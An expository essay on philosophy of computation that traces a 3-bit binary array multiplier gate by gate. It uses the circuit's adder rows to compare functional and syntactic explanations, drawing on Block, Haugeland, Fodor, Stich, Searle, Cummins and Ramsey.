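# Explaining a part of a computing system by its task or by the symbols it transforms: the adder inside a multiplier

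## A multiplier circuit and the adder inside it

A *functional description* of a part of a computing system states the task the part performs, such as adding two numbers. A *syntactic description* identifies the part's symbols by their physical form alone, such as a high or low voltage on a wire, and states which forms cause which. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued about how the two relate, because many of them think of the mind as a kind of program that runs on the brain, and programs can be described in both ways. Researchers now face the same issue with artificial neural networks, whose inner parts no engineer designed.

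Functional descriptions belong to a method of explanation called functional analysis. To explain how a system does something difficult, an investigator divides the system into parts that each do something easier, then says how the parts combine. The division is a *decomposition*, and each part's easier task is its *subtask*. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block uses the example of understanding language. One component might fetch each incoming word, a second might compare it with dictionary entries until it finds a match, and a third might retrieve that entry's grammar and meaning. Block admits that this is speculation, so he turns to a case whose steps are fully known, a program that multiplies *m* by *n* by starting from zero and adding *m* to it *n* times. Someone who knows the program knows how the machine multiplies, provided they already understand addition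 and a few simpler steps.

A circuit can also multiply without a program. The one below multiplies any two whole numbers from 0 to 7. It is small enough to trace by hand, wire by wire, and one of its parts is an adder.

### Bits and gates

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. In binary notation the places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from right to left, so 111 stands for 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 1010 for 8 + 2 = 10. An electronic circuit represents each bit by the voltage on a wire, which settles at one of two levels. Here a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. This choice is a convention, and the opposite one would give the same devices different truth tables.

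A logic gate is a small device whose output voltage depends only on the voltages at its inputs. A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 only when at least one input is 1. An XOR gate (short for "exclusive or") outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ.

The textbook chapter *Arithmetic Circuits* calls a network of such elements a *combinational circuit* if its wires form no loops. This kind of circuit has no memory, so once the voltages settle, its output depends only on its present input. A complete list of inputs and their outputs therefore describes all of its external behavior. The multiplier and each of its parts are combinational circuits.

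### Half adders and full adders

The sum of two bits is 0, 1 or 2. Since 2 is written as 10 in binary, the answer needs two digits. The right-hand digit is the *sum bit*, and the left-hand digit is the *carry*, which moves to the next column as in school arithmetic.

| x | y | Carry (x AND y) | Sum bit (x XOR y) | The two digits as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
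| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The carry column is the truth table of an AND gate, and the sum column is that of an XOR gate, so one gate of each type, connected to the same two inputs, adds two bits. Engineers call this pair a *half adder*. It works only because the notation is binary. As Block points out, an XOR gate detects whether two digits differ, and in binary that determines the last digit of their sum, because two equal digits always give a sum that ends in 0. This isn't true in decimal, where 0 + 0 ends in 0 but 1 + 1 ends in 2.

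In any column after the first, a carry may arrive from the right, so there are three bits to add. A *full adder* adds them.

| x | y | z | Carry | Sum bit | The two digits as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

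The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Different arrangements of gates produce this table. *Arithmetic Circuits* has one with seven gates. The University of Maryland's *Circuits*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to make a full adder out of two half adders. The first adds x and y, the second adds z to the resulting sum bit, and an OR gate combines the two carries into one. This arrangement takes five gates, if an XOR gate counts as one.

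This second design combines the two carries with an OR gate. Deep Springs College's *magic addition machines* (2026) recounts a logic class in which a student did the same, but the instructor used an XOR gate. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, so the designs are equivalent as long as the two half adders never both produce a carry. Thinking about numbers shows that they never do. Each carry is worth 2, so two carries would be worth 4, but three bits add up to at most 3.

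One can also show this without thinking about numbers. The first carry is 1 only if x and y are both 1, which makes x XOR y 0. The second carry comes from an AND gate that takes this 0 as an input, so it is 0 too. "1" and "0" could be "high" and "low" here, or any other pair of labels. The instructor assigned this proof as homework, asking for "no reference to the external meaning" of what the students were building. Both arguments are sound and establish the same fact about the same wires, but the first relies on a functional description of the half adders and the second on a syntactic one.

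### From long multiplication to a circuit

Long multiplication works in binary as it does in decimal. One multiplies the first number by each digit of the second, shifts each result to its proper place, and adds the results. Each of these shifted results is a *partial product*. Since a binary digit is either 0 or 1, every partial product is either zero or a shifted copy of the first number. For 7 × 7, all three are copies:

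```
        1 1 1     7
      × 1 1 1     7
  -----------
        1 1 1     first partial product, worth 7
      1 1 1       second partial product, worth 14
    1 1 1         third partial product, worth 28
  -----------
  1 1 0 0 0 1     49
```

A single AND gate multiplies one bit by another, because 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product of two bits is 0. Multiplying two three-bit numbers involves nine pairs of bits, so nine AND gates produce all three partial products at once. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes this as the easy part of multiplication and the additions as the hard part. The lecture presents a design called an array multiplier, in which each row of adders adds one more partial product to the total of the earlier ones. A row uses a full adder wherever it must add three bits and a half adder wherever it must add only two.

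The digits of the first number are a2, a1 and a0, from left to right, and those of the second are b2, b1 and b0. The output of the AND gate that multiplies a1 by b0 is written a1b0. The lowest digit of the first partial product, a0b0, is alone in its column, so it goes straight to the output. The *first adder row*, two half adders with a full adder between them, adds the upper two bits of the first partial product to the three bits of the second. Its lowest output bit is a finished digit of the answer. The second adder row, one half adder and two full adders, adds the third partial product to the remaining three bits.

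So the whole circuit has 9 AND gates, 3 half adders and 3 full adders. By the same rule, a multiplier for 4-bit numbers should need 16 AND gates and three rows of four adders, with two half adders in the first row and one in each of the others. That makes 4 half adders and 8 full adders, which matches the parts list for the 4-bit circuit on Virtual Labs, a site with online laboratory exercises.

People can build the 3-bit version with no more background than this. It was the only problem on the midterm exam at Deep Springs. The instructor let students reuse the adders from earlier problem sets and reports that nearly all the students produced a working design.

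### Tracing 7 × 7

When both numbers are 7, all six input bits are 1, so all nine AND gates output 1. The table shows the signals as they pass through the six adders. "Place" is the place value of the adder's column.

| Adder | Place | Inputs | Values for 7 × 7 | Carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row, half adder A | 2 | a1b0, a0b1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First row, full adder B | 4 | a2b0, a1b1, carry from A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
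| First row, half adder C | 8 | a2b1, carry from B | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second row, half adder D | 4 | a0b2, sum bit from B | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second row, full adder E | 8 | a1b2, sum bit from C, carry from D | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second row, full adder F | 16 | a2b2, carry from C, carry from E | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row adds 11, the upper two bits of the first partial product, to 111, the second partial product. The 11 can be written as 011 so that both numbers have the same length. The row's output is 1010, which consists of the carry from C followed by the sum bits of C, B and A. The lowest of these bits, 0, goes to the output of the multiplier. The other three, 101, go to the second row, which adds the third partial product, 111, and produces 1100. The multiplier's full output is this 1100, followed by the 0 from the first row and the 1 that went straight through from the first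 AND gate. This gives 110001, which is 32 + 16 + 1 = 49.

### One row, two descriptions

The first adder row has five input wires and four output wires. When the circuit multiplies 7 by 7, all five inputs are at high voltage, and the outputs settle at high, low, high, low. A full syntactic description would list the outputs for all 32 combinations of high and low inputs, or state, gate by gate, how the voltage on each wire depends on the voltages on others. Someone who had this description could predict the row's output in every case without knowing anything about numbers.

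The row is also a device that adds. In the multiplication of 7 by 7 it adds 3 and 7 and gets 10. (The digits that it handles start in the twos column, so within the whole multiplication they are worth 6 and 14, and their sum is worth 20. The row adds correctly on either way of counting.)

To get from the first description to the second, one needs an *interpretation mapping*, a rule that assigns numbers or other values to physical states. For the adder row the rule has two steps. It assigns 1 to a high voltage and 0 to a low one, and it then reads each group of wires as a binary numeral, so that the wires contribute 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to their position. Let *I* be this mapping, and let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the pattern of voltages that the row produces when pattern *x* is on its first two input wires and pattern *y* is on the other three. The statement that the row adds then comes to this:

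*I*(*R*(*x*, *y*)) = *I*(*x*) + *I*(*y*), for every *x* and *y*.

On the left-hand side, the circuit runs and then someone interprets the result. On the right-hand side, someone interprets the inputs and then adds them. The row is an adder under this mapping because both sides always give the same number.

Block makes the same point about a half adder by writing down two functions. One maps symbols to symbols, so the numerals '1' and '1' yield the numeral '10'. The other maps numbers to numbers, so one and one yield two. The two functions are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, and for Block this explains how a device that only manipulates symbols manages to add. He insists that the match must hold for every computation the machine could have performed, not just those it does perform.

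The multiplier shows why that condition matters. Each of the two partial products that feed the first row is either zero or a copy of the same number, so only 17 of the 32 possible input patterns ever reach the row. It never has to add 3 and 4, for instance. But saying that the row adds is also a claim about the patterns that never reach it. If an engineer cut the row out of the circuit and set its input wires to 3 and 4, the output would be 0111, which is 7.

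Both descriptions of the row are true, but they don't always divide the circuit in the same way. An AND gate that forms one bit of a partial product multiplies two digits, while the AND gate inside a half adder works out a carry. The two gates can be identical hardware with identical truth tables, so a syntactic description of either gate on its own would fit the other. Their subtasks differ because of their positions in the circuit. This also gives some reason to doubt Block's view that adders deal in numbers and gates only in numerals. His view seems right for the XOR gate as a detector of differences. It is less clear for the nine AND gates, which one can just as easily describe as multiplying numbers that are each 0 or 1.

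The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related and better-known distinction in *Vision* (1982) between three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The first adder row adds because a product is the sum of its partial products. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The row adds in binary, column by column, with carries. The implementational level covers the physical machinery, which here consists of transistors and wires. A functional description belongs to the computational level, but a syntactic description has no level of its own because it follows the steps of the algorithm and leaves out what the symbols stand for.

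Someone who has the complete syntactic description of the multiplier can already work out what every wire will do for every input. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that this person would still learn a good deal from being told that the first row adds, and he has based an argument about representation on inner subtasks of this kind. A sceptic will answer that the gates fix everything that happens in the circuit, and that "adder" is just a convenient name for a group of gates.

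## Explaining a circuit by the shapes of its symbols

The sceptic has a strong case. The transistors in an AND gate switch on or off according to the voltages that reach them. If engineers decided that a high voltage stood for 0, or for nothing, every gate in the multiplier would still produce the same output voltages from the same input voltages. A gate responds to a symbol's physical form and is unaffected by its meaning. Philosophers call the form of a symbol its *syntax* and its meaning its *semantics*.

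All digital computers work this way, and from the 1960s on, several philosophers built a theory of mind on that fact. Their arguments include the best case for explaining a system by syntax alone.

### Tokens and rules

John Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981) explains computers using games. A *formal system*, in Haugeland's sense, is a game in which players move tokens according to rules. Its tokens, starting position and allowed moves are enough to define it. In peg solitaire, for example, a player jumps one peg over its neighbor into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. The color and weight of the pegs don't matter, nor does anything that happens away from the board. Haugeland describes a second game, with two baskets and 33 dominoes, in which the player switches certain groups of three dominoes from basket to basket. This game looks nothing like solitaire, but each position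 and move in one corresponds to a position and move in the other, so he counts them as essentially the same game.

A syntactic description is abstract in this way. It leaves out what the tokens mean and most of their physics. In the multiplier, it matters only whether a voltage is high or low, so someone could build the same circuit out of water pipes and valves.

Haugeland defines a computer as an *automatic* formal system, a device that moves its own tokens according to the rules. People can also interpret each token as standing for something. The rules are *truth-preserving* if they lead from true statements only to other true statements. In school algebra, for example, a student can cancel terms and multiply out brackets to get from one true equation to another without thinking about what the letters stand for. Haugeland's slogan for this is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics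 will take care of itself." He calls a machine that achieves this a *semantic engine*, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The slogan holds only under an interpretation that fits the rules, and such interpretations are rare. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of the ten digits and five arithmetical signs, such as "= 5 = 1 ÷". With their usual meanings, the strings are nonsense. There are more than a trillion ways to shuffle those meanings among the fifteen symbols. One of them turns this string into 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which is false, and the machine's other strings are also false under it. Another turns the string into 1 + 1 = 2 and makes all the others true as well.

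An interpretation plays no part in how the machine works, since the machine would print the same strings whichever interpretation anyone chose, or if nobody chose one. But a person who has found the good interpretation can use it to predict what the machine will print next. If the machine has printed "7 4 0 1", which means "9 − 6 =" under that interpretation, the next symbol should be the one that stands for 3.

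The first adder row is a very small semantic engine. Its gates transform voltages, and the resulting voltages represent the correct sums under the interpretation mapping.

### From computers to minds

Semantic engines appealed to philosophers because they offered a way around the old problem of how meaning could guide a physical process. Someone who believes that rain will cancel the match, and then sees rain, concludes that there will be no match. The conclusion follows from what the two beliefs mean, but if the brain is a physical system, each step must also have a physical cause. Supposing that something inside the head understands the thoughts and applies the rules of reasoning to them does not solve the problem, because the reasoning of this *homunculus* (Latin for "little man") would need explaining just as much as the person's.

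The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes how computation seemed to remove the need for a homunculus. Mathematicians had found that in many fields, though not in all of mathematics, rules that depend only on the form of symbols can preserve the relevant relations of meaning. This ties semantics to syntax. Alan Turing had shown how a machine could carry out such rules, which ties syntax to physical causes. So if thoughts involve symbols in the brain, a chain of thoughts can be a purely physical process and still respect what the thoughts mean. The encyclopedia calls this a compatibility proof and warns that it is weak evidence for the theory, because it shows only that minds could work this way.

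Jerry Fodor turned the idea into a constraint on psychology in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). Under his *formality condition*, mental processes operate on representations only by virtue of their form, so no mental process can depend on whether a representation is true or what it refers to. Fodor admits that he cannot define "form" in general and uses the metaphor of shape instead.

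Fodor is much clearer about the consequences. One of his examples is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that answered questions about a set of blocks and moved them on request. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. In Fodor's terms, all the program's beliefs were false, and this made no difference to its computations.

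The formality condition still leaves some room for content, philosophers' term for the meaning of a mental representation. Oedipus, in the Greek tragedy, wants to marry Jocasta and doesn't know that she is his mother. Fodor points out that Oedipus will behave very differently depending on whether he thinks of her as "Jocasta" or as "my mother". According to Fodor, the two representations can have different effects because they differ in form. He concludes that psychologists can probably classify thoughts by content, as long as differences in content go along with differences in form.

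If differences in content affect behavior only when form also differs, why should a psychologist mention content at all?

### Stich and Searle

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should stop mentioning what inner symbols represent. His *syntactic theory of mind*, presented in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), keeps the symbols and the causal relations between them. Its generalizations are about syntactic types, which are classes of symbols with the same form.

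In *Representation in classical computational theories*, the second chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) quotes Stich's account of a woman named Mary who runs out of a burning building. The everyday explanation is that she noticed smoke, concluded that there was a fire and wanted to get out. In Stich's version, inhaling smoke causes Mary to acquire a "B-state", which consists of a string of symbols. This B-state and another she already had, in the form of an if-then sentence, together cause her to acquire a third. She also has a long-standing "D-state", again in the form of an if-then sentence. Stich notes in parentheses which belief or desire each state corresponds to, but the causal explanation doesn't depend on these notes.

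Ramsey also reports why Stich thought content unfit for science. Content depends partly on relations between the head and the outside world, so classifying mental states by content may not match the causes at work inside the head. Stich also held that people work out what others believe by imagining what they themselves would say in a similar situation, which makes their judgments vague, dependent on context, and unreliable about people very different from themselves, such as small children or people with a mental illness. Many philosophers reject this account of how people ascribe beliefs, but Ramsey observes that many of them would still concede that syntactic properties fix a symbol's causal role. This is the part of Stich's case that matters most for the multiplier.

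In a well-known reply, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that psychologists need content to treat thinking as rational. Ramsey answers with a dilemma. If being rational means following the rules of logic, uninterpreted symbols can be rational, because logical rules apply to form. If it means acting on beliefs and desires, Pylyshyn has assumed the states that Stich wants to do without.

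The philosopher Frances Egan (1989) attacked Stich's theory more directly. Stich had claimed that syntactic theories capture more generalizations than theories of content do. Egan replied that syntactic theories capture none that theories of content miss, and that they seem unable to capture many regularities in behavior that are easy to explain by content. Stich has since said that he doesn't think his account fits comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units, such as an artificial neural network.

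The philosopher John Searle also denied that computation involves content, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese receives Chinese characters through a slot. He looks up their shapes in a rulebook and passes back other characters as the book directs. The people outside get sensible answers to their questions, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Ramsey separates two conclusions that Searle drew from this, that running a program is never enough for understanding and that a computer's symbols don't represent anything for the computer itself. The second matters more here. Ramsey quotes Searle's claim that digital computers "have, by definition, a syntax alone." In Searle's view, their symbols have only the meanings that programmers and users give them.

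Stich thinks psychology doesn't need content, so a purely syntactic theory could be good psychology. Searle thinks a computer has no content but a mind must have it, so such a theory would leave out the mind. Applied to the adder row, Stich's view allows that the voltages stand for numbers, but holds that we don't need this fact to explain the row. Someone who follows Searle will insist that the only numbers in the row are those people read into it.

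Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), argues against syntax too. He considers a machine that multiplies six by eight using repeated addition, and adds by manipulating zeros and ones. He says defenders of the computational theory grant that the multiplication depends entirely on an observer's interpretation, but insist that the zeros and ones are really there. Searle thinks this is inconsistent, since a physical voltage is a "1" only because someone treats it as one. This is as much a problem for Stich as for Fodor, because both rely on syntax to explain what people do.

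Searle's objection is less of a problem for a syntactic description of the multiplier. The voltage on each wire settles at one of two levels, and each gate's output depends on the levels of its inputs, whatever anyone thinks about it. Searle accepts that such patterns exist and that people can use them to predict later stages of a process from earlier ones, but he denies that a pattern counts as computation without someone to interpret it. We can describe which voltages cause which without calling the process computation or labeling the voltages "1" and "0".

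### What the list of gates settles

The syntactic account works very well for the first adder row. One can use the list of gates and wires to predict every output and to trace the voltage changes, from gate to gate, that produce it. No step in this explanation involves a number, since numbers have no charge or location and do not move electrons along wires.

The description is *causally complete*, meaning that the input voltages and the gates are together enough to cause every other voltage in the row. So the fact that the row adds can't be a further cause of those voltages.

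It doesn't follow that "adder" is just a convenient name. In a reply to Stich, Block argued that if a more detailed account always made a less detailed one unnecessary, the syntactic account would be unnecessary too, because a physical account is more detailed still. He called this argument the "Reductionist Cruncher". Ramsey objects that Stich was asking whether psychologists should classify the same symbols, at the same level, by form or by content, and wasn't recommending a lower level of description.

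Ramsey seems right about Stich, but the sceptic about adders does argue from the completeness of a lower level. The gates fix everything that happens in the adder, and the physics of the transistors fixes everything that happens in the gates. If this makes "adder" a mere name for a group of gates, then "AND gate" is a mere name for a group of transistors. Searle would accept this, since he holds that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. But a sceptic who agrees with him can no longer offer the list of gates as the real explanation.

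The list also leaves open a question that a small fault in the circuit can illustrate. Suppose a builder puts an OR gate where half adder A should have an XOR gate. The two gates give different outputs only when both inputs are 1, which happens here only when each of the numbers being multiplied is 3 or 7. The circuit still gives the right answer for 60 of the 64 possible pairs of numbers, but for 7 × 7 it gives 51 instead of 49.

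A syntactic description of the faulty circuit is as complete as a description of the sound one. It predicts the high voltage on the output wire for the twos place and traces it to its causes. But it gives no reason to call that voltage a mistake, because a mistake is a departure from a task and the description doesn't mention one. A syntactic description of the sound circuit likewise gives no reason to call its outputs products. Someone could add the interpretation mapping, check all 64 pairs, and find that the circuit always multiplies correctly, but this wouldn't explain why the changes in voltage always yield a product.

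### A shared assumption about beliefs

Ramsey thinks that the debate between Stich, Searle and their opponents went wrong early. Both critics assume that the symbols in a computational theory are representations only if they can stand in for beliefs, desires and the other states people use to explain each other's behavior. Ramsey calls this assumption the Standard Interpretation and finds it among defenders of the computational theory too, particularly Fodor. Searle rejects the computational theory of mind because he thinks its symbols are too unlike beliefs, while Stich rejects representations because he thinks beliefs have no place in science. Ramsey suggests that computational explanations have a use for representations that has nothing to do with beliefs.

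Ramsey also argues that the Standard Interpretation can't explain how a symbol serves as a representation. He compares symbols with coins. Someone might know what a quarter does inside a vending machine, and how it came to be worth 25 cents, and still not know that people exchange quarters for goods. Similarly, a theory might describe a symbol's effects on other symbols and its causal link to something in the world, and still not explain how the system uses the symbol to stand for that thing. He calls the demand for such an explanation the job description challenge.

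The adder row supports his diagnosis, at least in a simple case. Nobody thinks the voltage on a carry wire is a belief about a number. Most of Stich's objections to content don't apply to the adder row either. The interpretation mapping is exact, it gives the same result in every context, and nobody has to imagine being a circuit to use it. Searle's objection does apply, because people chose the mapping. That may not matter, since some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, hold that a system can compute without its states meaning anything.

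The remaining part of Stich's challenge is to show that appealing to content has a benefit. Ramsey takes this seriously, and he doesn't think it is enough to find generalizations that a syntactic theory misses. Anyone can invent a new way of classifying symbols, and each classification will come with its own generalizations. A defender of content has to show that the generalizations based on content are worth having. Ramsey tries to do this in his next chapter, starting from the subtasks that the parts of a system perform.

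## Explaining a part by its subtask

Ramsey's argument draws on the philosopher Robert Cummins's general account of how we explain what a system can do by citing what its parts can do, and on his account of what it takes for a machine to add.

### Abilities made of simpler abilities

Block applied functional analysis to language and multiplication. Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gives a general account of the method. For example, an assembly line can produce something complicated even if none of its workers could make the whole thing alone. To explain how the factory does it, one lists the simple jobs and how the line orders them.

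On this account, a part's function is whatever ability the explanation relies on. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps to explain how blood circulates, so pumping is the heart's function within that explanation.

Cummins thought that an analysis of an ability has more explanatory value if the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original one, if they differ from it in kind, and if it takes a complex organization to combine them. Dividing the multiplier into AND gates and two adder rows does only moderately well by this standard, because adding is easier than multiplying but is still arithmetic. Dividing the adders into gates does better, because an XOR gate only has to detect whether its two inputs differ, and a device can do that without doing arithmetic.

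The analysis has to stop at some parts, which Block calls *primitive processors*. A cognitive scientist describes what a primitive processor does and leaves how it works to electronics or physiology. Block imagines an AND gate made of three mice and a cat on a leash. When two of the mice are both let out to their cheese, the cat sees them and strains hard enough to lift a gate, which lets the third mouse reach its cheese. For the analysis, this is the same part as an electrical AND gate.

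Block's program for multiplying *m* by *n* is an example of the method in a machine with a memory. The machine has three registers, each holding a representation of one number. Register M holds *m*, register N holds *n*, and register A starts at 0. The machine checks whether N holds 0. If it does, the machine stops, and A holds the answer. If it doesn't, the machine subtracts 1 from N, adds *m* to A, and checks N again. The program breaks multiplication into four simpler abilities: adding, subtracting 1, setting a register to 0, and checking a register for 0. To multiply 7 by 7, it adds seven times, taking A through 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49, whereas the 3-bit circuit performs only two additions, one in each row.

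### What makes a machine an adder

Functional analysis lets us say that a part's function is to add, but it doesn't explain how a physical object could add. The plus function takes two numbers and yields a third, and numbers aren't states of any machine. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, answers that a machine works with numerals, which are physical, and so works indirectly with the numbers they represent.

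He says a machine *satisfies* a function if the function's inputs and outputs are literally states of the machine. A calculator satisfies a function from sequences of button presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) to states of its display. It can't satisfy plus, but it can *instantiate* plus by satisfying a function whose inputs and outputs we can interpret as those of plus.

Cummins compares this arrangement to Tower Bridge in London, which has two spans, one above the other, between a pair of towers. The top span is the plus function, which leads from a pair of numbers to their sum. The bottom span is the physical process, which leads from button presses to a display. The towers are the interpretation mapping, with one connecting the button presses to the two numbers and the other the display to the sum. The machine adds if both routes lead to the same number.

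The first adder row has already passed this same test. Like Block, Cummins includes inputs that the machine never receives. He also allows for breakdowns, since he requires only that the right display would *normally* follow.

A machine can satisfy a function without computing it. A mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings, and planets stay in their orbits without calculating them. For Cummins, a system computes a function by executing a program, which means going through steps that it simply satisfies. A cook who can add eggs to a bowl but doesn't know how to make hollandaise sauce can make it this way by following a recipe. Nothing has to supervise the order of the steps, as long as the result of each one causes the next. In the adder row, half adder A passes its carry to full adder B, which passes its own carry to half adder C.

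Cummins thinks that an adding machine's states represent numbers because the machine adds. He grants that the reverse is also true in a sense, but he considers it less important. Suppose a factory puts the wrong labels on a calculator's buttons and crosses the wires in its display. A display that looks like "5" still means five to us, but in the machine it may stand for some other number. To find out which, we would look for a mapping that makes the machine's behavior match addition. According to Cummins, no further fact about the states makes them represent numbers.

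This means nobody can make a state represent something just by intending it to. Galileo used lines in a geometrical figure to represent times and speeds, and areas to represent distances. Cummins says the areas do represent distances, because the geometry of the figure matches the way bodies move. A programmer might say that part of a bridge-playing program represents the opponent's hand. Cummins thinks that if the program fails, the programmer should say only that this part was *meant* to represent the hand. The fault may lie in the processes that use the data, and correcting them can make the representation succeed without any change to the data.

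### From subtasks to inner representations

Ramsey adapts this account to the inside of a system. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he even redraws Cummins's bridge to make room for inner sub-routines and the states that pass between them. He makes the argument in the third chapter, *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, and it comes to this when we apply it to the multiplier:

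1. We explain how the system multiplies by identifying parts that perform subtasks, and one of the subtasks is adding.
2. A part can add only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers.
3. Some of these inputs and outputs are states inside the system, because one part's output is another part's input.
4. So the explanation treats some of the system's inner states as representations of numbers.

Ramsey calls these states *input-output representations*. François Tonneau, a psychologist who reviewed the book, restates the argument using a person who multiplies 23 by 57. The numerals the person receives and the answer, "1311", clearly represent numbers. If a theory breaks the multiplication into a series of additions, each addition needs its own inputs and outputs. Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011) quotes Ramsey as saying that systems that add "treat their inputs and outputs as symbols standing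 for things like numbers."

The argument works only if the system has parts with subtasks. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, Ramsey accepts that the inputs and outputs of a whole system could represent things even if none of the states in between did. A memory chip that stores all 64 products of the numbers from 0 to 7 would be a multiplier of this kind. It would turn numerals for two numbers into a numeral for their product, but no part of it would add, so it would have no inner states that stand for the numbers being added.

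The argument also avoids the Standard Interpretation, because it doesn't treat a voltage as a belief. Ramsey answers the job description challenge by saying that these inner states serve as the numerals an adder needs.

Ramsey concludes that anyone who explains an ability by subtasks of this kind is committed to inner representations. He regards it as an open empirical question whether the brain uses representations at all.

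If Cummins is right about adding machines, the second premise is true but has little content. Saying that the row's voltages stand for numbers would mean only that the row's behavior matches addition under a mapping. The conclusion wouldn't include any fact about the circuit that the syntactic description had left out. It would matter only if describing the row as an adder helped to explain something, which it might do in four ways.

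### Why the output is a product

The most important is that it explains why the circuit multiplies. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers to multiply, and let *p*, *q* and *r* be the results of multiplying *a* by the digits b0, b1 and b2. Each is either 0 or *a*. The digits of *b* are worth 1, 2 and 4, so

*a* × *b* = *p* + 2*q* + 4*r*.

The circuit sends the lowest bit of *p* straight to the output. Call this bit *p*₀, and let *p*′ be the number that the other two bits represent, so that *p* = *p*₀ + 2*p*′. The first adder row adds *p*′ and *q*. If *s* is their sum, then

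*a* × *b* = *p*₀ + 2(*p*′ + *q*) + 4*r* = *p*₀ + 2*s* + 4*r*.

The lowest bit of *s* also goes to the output. Call it *s*₀, and let *s*′ be the number that the remaining bits represent, so that *s* = *s*₀ + 2*s*′. The second adder row adds *s*′ and *r*. If *t* is their sum, then

*a* × *b* = *p*₀ + 2*s*₀ + 4(*s*′ + *r*) = *p*₀ + 2*s*₀ + 4*t*.

The output wires carry the four bits of *t*, followed by *s*₀ and *p*₀, so they represent this number. For 7 × 7, *p*′ is 3, *s* is 10, *s*′ is 5 and *t* is 12, which gives 1 + 0 + 48 = 49.

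This proof relies only on the facts that each row adds and that the wires put each bit in its proper place, without referring to any gates. But it does refer to the number *s*, which only wires inside the circuit represent.

Block's program has an even shorter proof. At the start, A holds 0 and N holds *n*, so the number in A plus *m* times the number in N equals *m* × *n*. Each time around the loop, the number in A grows by *m* and the number in N shrinks by 1, so this total stays the same. When N reaches 0, A holds *m* × *n*. The proof works because the machine *adds* *m* to A, and it would work for any device that did the same.

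The same proof works for a multiplier for 32-bit numbers, except that it has more rows. We could check the 3-bit circuit without a proof by trying all 64 pairs of inputs, which takes a few minutes, but the 32-bit multiplier has about 18 billion billion pairs.

The sceptic could also write a logical formula for each output wire and reason about high and low voltages. But the explanation must show why the output is a *product*, which is a fact about numbers, so it has to use the interpretation mapping at some point. Applying the mapping only to the outer wires would be enough to establish that the circuit multiplies, but it would treat the circuit as a single block and wouldn't explain what the first row contributes.

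The gate list is still needed to show that each row adds, which the proof assumes. In each half adder or full adder, the number of inputs that are 1 equals twice the carry plus the sum bit. Each carry goes to a column worth twice as much, so the total value is preserved and the row's output equals the sum of its two inputs. This part of the explanation starts from gates, but it also assigns numerical values to the wires between them.

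### Putting in a different adder

The proof doesn't depend on *how* the first row adds. An engineer could replace the row with a small memory that stores the answers for all 32 input patterns, or with a circuit that computes the carries by another method, and the multiplier would still work. So we can use the functional description to see what we can change without breaking the multiplier.

We can often work out what could replace the row from the syntactic description too. Any device that produces the same output voltages from the same input voltages can replace it, and we can say so without mentioning numbers. Block's cat and mice could replace a gate for the same reason. If the new part has to fit the old wires, the sceptic needs only the truth table to identify a replacement.

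The functional description is more useful when a redesign changes the signals. Suppose an engineer rewires the circuit so that the first row adds the second and third partial products and the second row then adds the first. Many of the inner wires now carry different voltages, so a table of the old row's inputs and outputs doesn't show what the new row must do. But anyone who knows that the rows add can see that the answer will be the same, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

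Block compares two multipliers that accept and produce decimal numerals. One converts them to binary, multiplies in binary and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block doesn't count them as computationally equivalent, even though they always give the same answers. If both multiply by repeated addition, each contains an adder. That word describes the task the two parts share, though they handle different symbols according to different rules.

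However, the row doesn't have to be an adder for the multiplier to work. A memory with the right answers for the 17 input patterns that reach the row, and nonsense for the other 15, would work just as well in this circuit, even though it couldn't add 3 and 4.

### A carry that never arrives

The case for a functional description is especially clear when a circuit fails. Suppose the wire from half adder A to full adder B breaks, so that the carry out of the first row's lowest position always reads as 0. When the circuit multiplies 7 by 7, the first row should add 3 and 7 to get 10. Without the carry from A, it gets 1000 in binary, which is 8. The second row then receives 4 instead of 5, adds 7 to it and gets 11. The output is 101101, or 45.

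The same circuit still multiplies 6 by 5 correctly, giving 30. In binary, 5 is 101. Its middle digit is 0, so the second partial product is zero and half adder A has nothing to carry.

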